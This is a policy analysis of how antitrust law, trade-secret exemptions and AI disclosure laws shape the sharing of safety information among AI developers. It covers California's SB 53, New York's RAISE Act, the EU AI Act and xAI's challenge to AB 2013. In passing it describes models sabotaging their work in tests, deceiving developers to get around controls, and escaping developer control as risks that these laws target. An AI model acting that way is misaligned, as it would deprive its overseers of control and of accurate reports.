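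The survey concerned slowing down, which raises harder antitrust questions than sharing safety techniques does. If most experts see no need for an exemption even for slowing down, there is less need for one when a company only explains how it made its model safer. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and Altman said that it didn't have to wait for one. These views seem at odds with Toner's report that company lawyers advise limiting information sharing for fear of antitrust liability, though she was writing about distillation. The fear may be exaggerated, or it may be an excuse to withhold information that a company would rather keep private anyway.

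The guidance experts mentioned most specifically is the business review letter. A company or group describes a plan to the Justice Department, which replies whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department issued such a letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to exchange information about cyberattacks. An AI group could request a letter about sharing alignment methods, listing the kinds of information it would exchange and the topics it would forbid.

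A favourable letter doesn't give companies immunity. Private companies can still sue for three times their losses, and the department can change its position. The letter may also come late. One expert in the Chamber's survey asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another doubted how well today's agencies would do the job. Still, a favourable letter would remove much of the uncertainty for a plan limited to techniques, and a company that then declined to take part would find it harder to blame antitrust law.

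Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed going further, with a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September the proposal was part of the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal, which described the chances of any AI measure passing before the end of the year as slim. The Forum's members already exchange information on subjects close to most of these. "Loss of control" is the broadest subject and might cover methods for training a model to accept correction. But an exemption would only permit companies to share such methods, and a developer that regards them as part of its training recipe would still have commercial reasons to refuse.

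## Laws that require safety disclosure and their trade-secret exemptions

California, New York and the European Union require companies that train the largest models to disclose safety information they would otherwise keep private. Their laws keep the training recipe out of public view by separating what a developer must publish, what it gives only to a regulator, and what it may withhold from the published version.

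| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summary of training content, and often a shortened framework and model report |
| Regulator only | Serious incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours, and the same summaries | Full framework and model report, serious incidents, and documentation of training on request |
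| May stay out of the public version | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | The same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, though most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how they decide whether a model is dangerous and how they protect its weights. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For example, a model might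 help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

The training recipe is not one of the ten topics. The closest topic is the developer's approach to "applying mitigations", which the developer can describe in general terms. Suppose a developer has reduced sabotage in its tests from 8 to 1 percent by training on 40,000 examples of models admitting their mistakes. It could probably comply by writing that it trains models against sabotage and checks the results before release. The examples would stay private without any redaction, because the law doesn't require developers to disclose them.

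The trade-secret clause, section 22757.12(f), covers whatever the developer does write down. It allows redactions "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", to protect its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer initially decides which redactions are necessary and doesn't need prior approval. The clause doesn't require it to send the state the unredacted version.

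Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Most incidents count only if they cause death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count, except in a test designed to provoke the behaviour. So if a model sabotages its work in such a test, the developer does not have to report an incident, although it may have to cover the result in its published risk summary.

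According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. From 2027, the emergency office must also give the legislature an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, excluding trade secrets.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act copies much of SB 53 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Its trade-secret clause, section 1421(5), permits redactions for the same reasons as SB 53, with the same duties to explain them and keep the unredacted original for five years. The clause was unchanged in October 2026 in Public.Law's copy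 of the codified law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

The version before the amendment was stricter about records. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it would have required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. They would also have had to send a copy, with redactions allowed, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

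The final act restores some of this power indirectly, by letting a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules that require developers to submit their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. Before passing incident reports to other government bodies, the office may consider any risk to trade secrets but does not have to, whereas Californian officials must "strongly consider" it.

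New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened registration for large developers on 10 November 2026. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies register by giving their owners, addresses and contacts, which reveal nothing about training.

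### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document much more about training, but mostly for regulators. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the provider of a general-purpose model must document its training methods, its main design choices and why it made them, and how it obtained and filtered its data. For the most capable models, the provider must also document alignment training. The European Commission's AI Office can ask to see this documentation. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a regulator routine access to a comparable account of how a model was trained.

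Article 78 requires the Commission, national regulators and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Articles 53 and 55 extend this protection to information about general-purpose models. The public gets a summary of the training content. In its template for this summary, the Commission asks large companies to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content.

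The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish shortened versions where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

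### What a published report contains

SB 53 lets a developer put the required report in the system card that accompanies a new model. Such a card can say little about training. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 names broad sources of training data, such as public web pages, paid contractors and text written by other models. It also says that Anthropic trained the model further to be helpful, honest and harmless, using feedback from people and AI systems. Most of the card covers test results, including those for deception and sabotage.

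The card doesn't give the proportions of the data, the full set of reinforcement-learning tasks or the rewards. A competitor could learn which dangers Anthropic tests for and how the model performed, but could not repeat the training. Anthropic revealed more about its alignment training in *Teaching Claude Why*, which no disclosure law required it to publish.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

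California's AB 2013 bears more directly on training know-how than SB 53 does. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* These topics include the sources or owners of datasets, the approximate amount of data, why the developer cleaned or processed it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law exempts certain security, aviation and military systems but has no similar exemption for trade secrets.

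xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its request for a preliminary injunction, it said the law hands competitors "a roadmap" to its methods (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

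Part of xAI's case rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property protected by the amendment. But it held that a pesticide maker could expect confidentiality only for data it had submitted while the law promised to keep them secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. So a disclosure law can take property, but a company has to show that it would lose a real secret.

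Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California found that xAI had not shown that the information AB 2013 would make it disclose qualified as a trade secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he allowed xAI to bring the case because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but found the property claim too abstract.

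xAI's other main argument is that California is forcing it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this test, and it is the one xAI wants.
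- Under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, the state may require factual, uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. He concluded that it was too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win its speech claim later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in effect.

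California replies that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product, that the law requires only a high-level account, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its brief, the state also claims "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), one of the groups supporting the state, adds that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. xAI answers that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

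That could be true of an unusual source that no competitor has thought of, but hardly of the groups that companies have named. OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader can't tell from these categories how much of the trainers' work went into teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. xAI's own summary uses similarly broad groups. If the state accepts such summaries, the property argument looks weak. It would be stronger if the state demanded the names of individual datasets. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

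The speech argument matters more for safety disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad victory for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief for California, thinks the courts will probably side with the state. But Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the Ninth Circuit has already blocked a law that required online services to give their opinion on risks to children. They advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements.

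SB 53 could be more vulnerable than AB 2013 on this point, since assessing catastrophic risk involves more judgement than listing data sources. But it is much safer against the property claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets. A 9 November ruling on California's climate rules suggests that the Ninth Circuit may treat parts of a disclosure law differently. The court let the state require companies to report their direct emissions but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

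### Federal proposals and evaluators' access

Members of Congress have proposed three federal laws for frontier AI, none of which has passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) says all three would set up government evaluations under a regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the regulator would need enough information to decide whether to approve it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government the most access by placing its evaluators inside AI companies.

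Evaluators inside a company could see how a safety technique fits into the rest of training, which published summaries don't show. If the evaluators were government employees, the federal Trade Secrets Act would make it a crime for them to disclose trade secrets they learned at work unless the law authorised it, and public-records law would exempt those secrets from release. But contractors may not count as government employees, so a statute that relies on outside experts should impose the same duty of confidentiality on them directly. Congress would also have to decide how long evaluators who have seen several companies' training methods must wait before working for one of them.

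### Whether exemptions hide safety failures

Developers could use a trade-secret exemption to hide a safety failure. Outsiders can't tell whether a redacted paragraph in a safety framework contains a reward formula or an embarrassing test result. Other industries give some reason for suspicion. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* reports that food, drug and car companies fought disclosure laws that later made their products safer, sometimes by calling the laws an attack on trade secrets. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that courts have denied defendants access to the source code of software that produced evidence against them.

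SB 53 offers some protection against this. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A document can mislead by omission, so the law firm ZwillGen warns developers against excessive redaction. SB 53 also bars developers from stopping employees who handle the most serious risks from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The DTSA also protects anyone who reveals a trade secret to the government in confidence solely to report a suspected violation of law. Katyal sees whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy, but it depends on an employee noticing the problem and being willing to risk their career.

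The opposing argument is that companies would record less if they had to publish everything. An engineer who expects competitors to read a risk assessment might write "we improved the safeguards" and leave out which versions failed and why. Investigators would then find little of use even with full access to the company's files. This seems likely for training details, because a frank explanation of a failure is also negative know-how that a competitor could use.

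Even with a trade-secret exemption, developers have other reasons to be vague. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a promise to stop a release if sabotage exceeds 2 percent is riskier than a promise to "consider" the test results, even though neither reveals a secret. Developers would also still fear lawsuits, because redacting the published copy wouldn't keep the original out of court.

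Letting a regulator read the unredacted version would address much of both concerns. The company could avoid publishing its reward formula, and an official could check that the redacted passage did not conceal a failure. The EU's rules come closest to this, and New York could move towards it by writing new rules. Another New York bill, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law*, would provide for outside verifiers to check whether developers follow their frameworks, but the developer would hire the verifier, which might be lenient to avoid losing a client. Wider access also creates more opportunities for theft, so a regulator should probably inspect the most sensitive parts at the company's offices and not keep copies.

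These laws would give competitors few new safety techniques. Competitors can read the public frameworks and may copy a testing procedure or a threshold for delaying release, but the most useful details of a failure go to officials who must protect them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in other states would then learn about a failure sooner, but another developer with the same problem still might not hear of it. New York's power to require more information after incidents could help if the office published the general lesson, for example that a certain kind of monitoring had failed. Like members of the Frontier Model Forum, competitors would then know what to test for but would usually have to find their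 own remedy.
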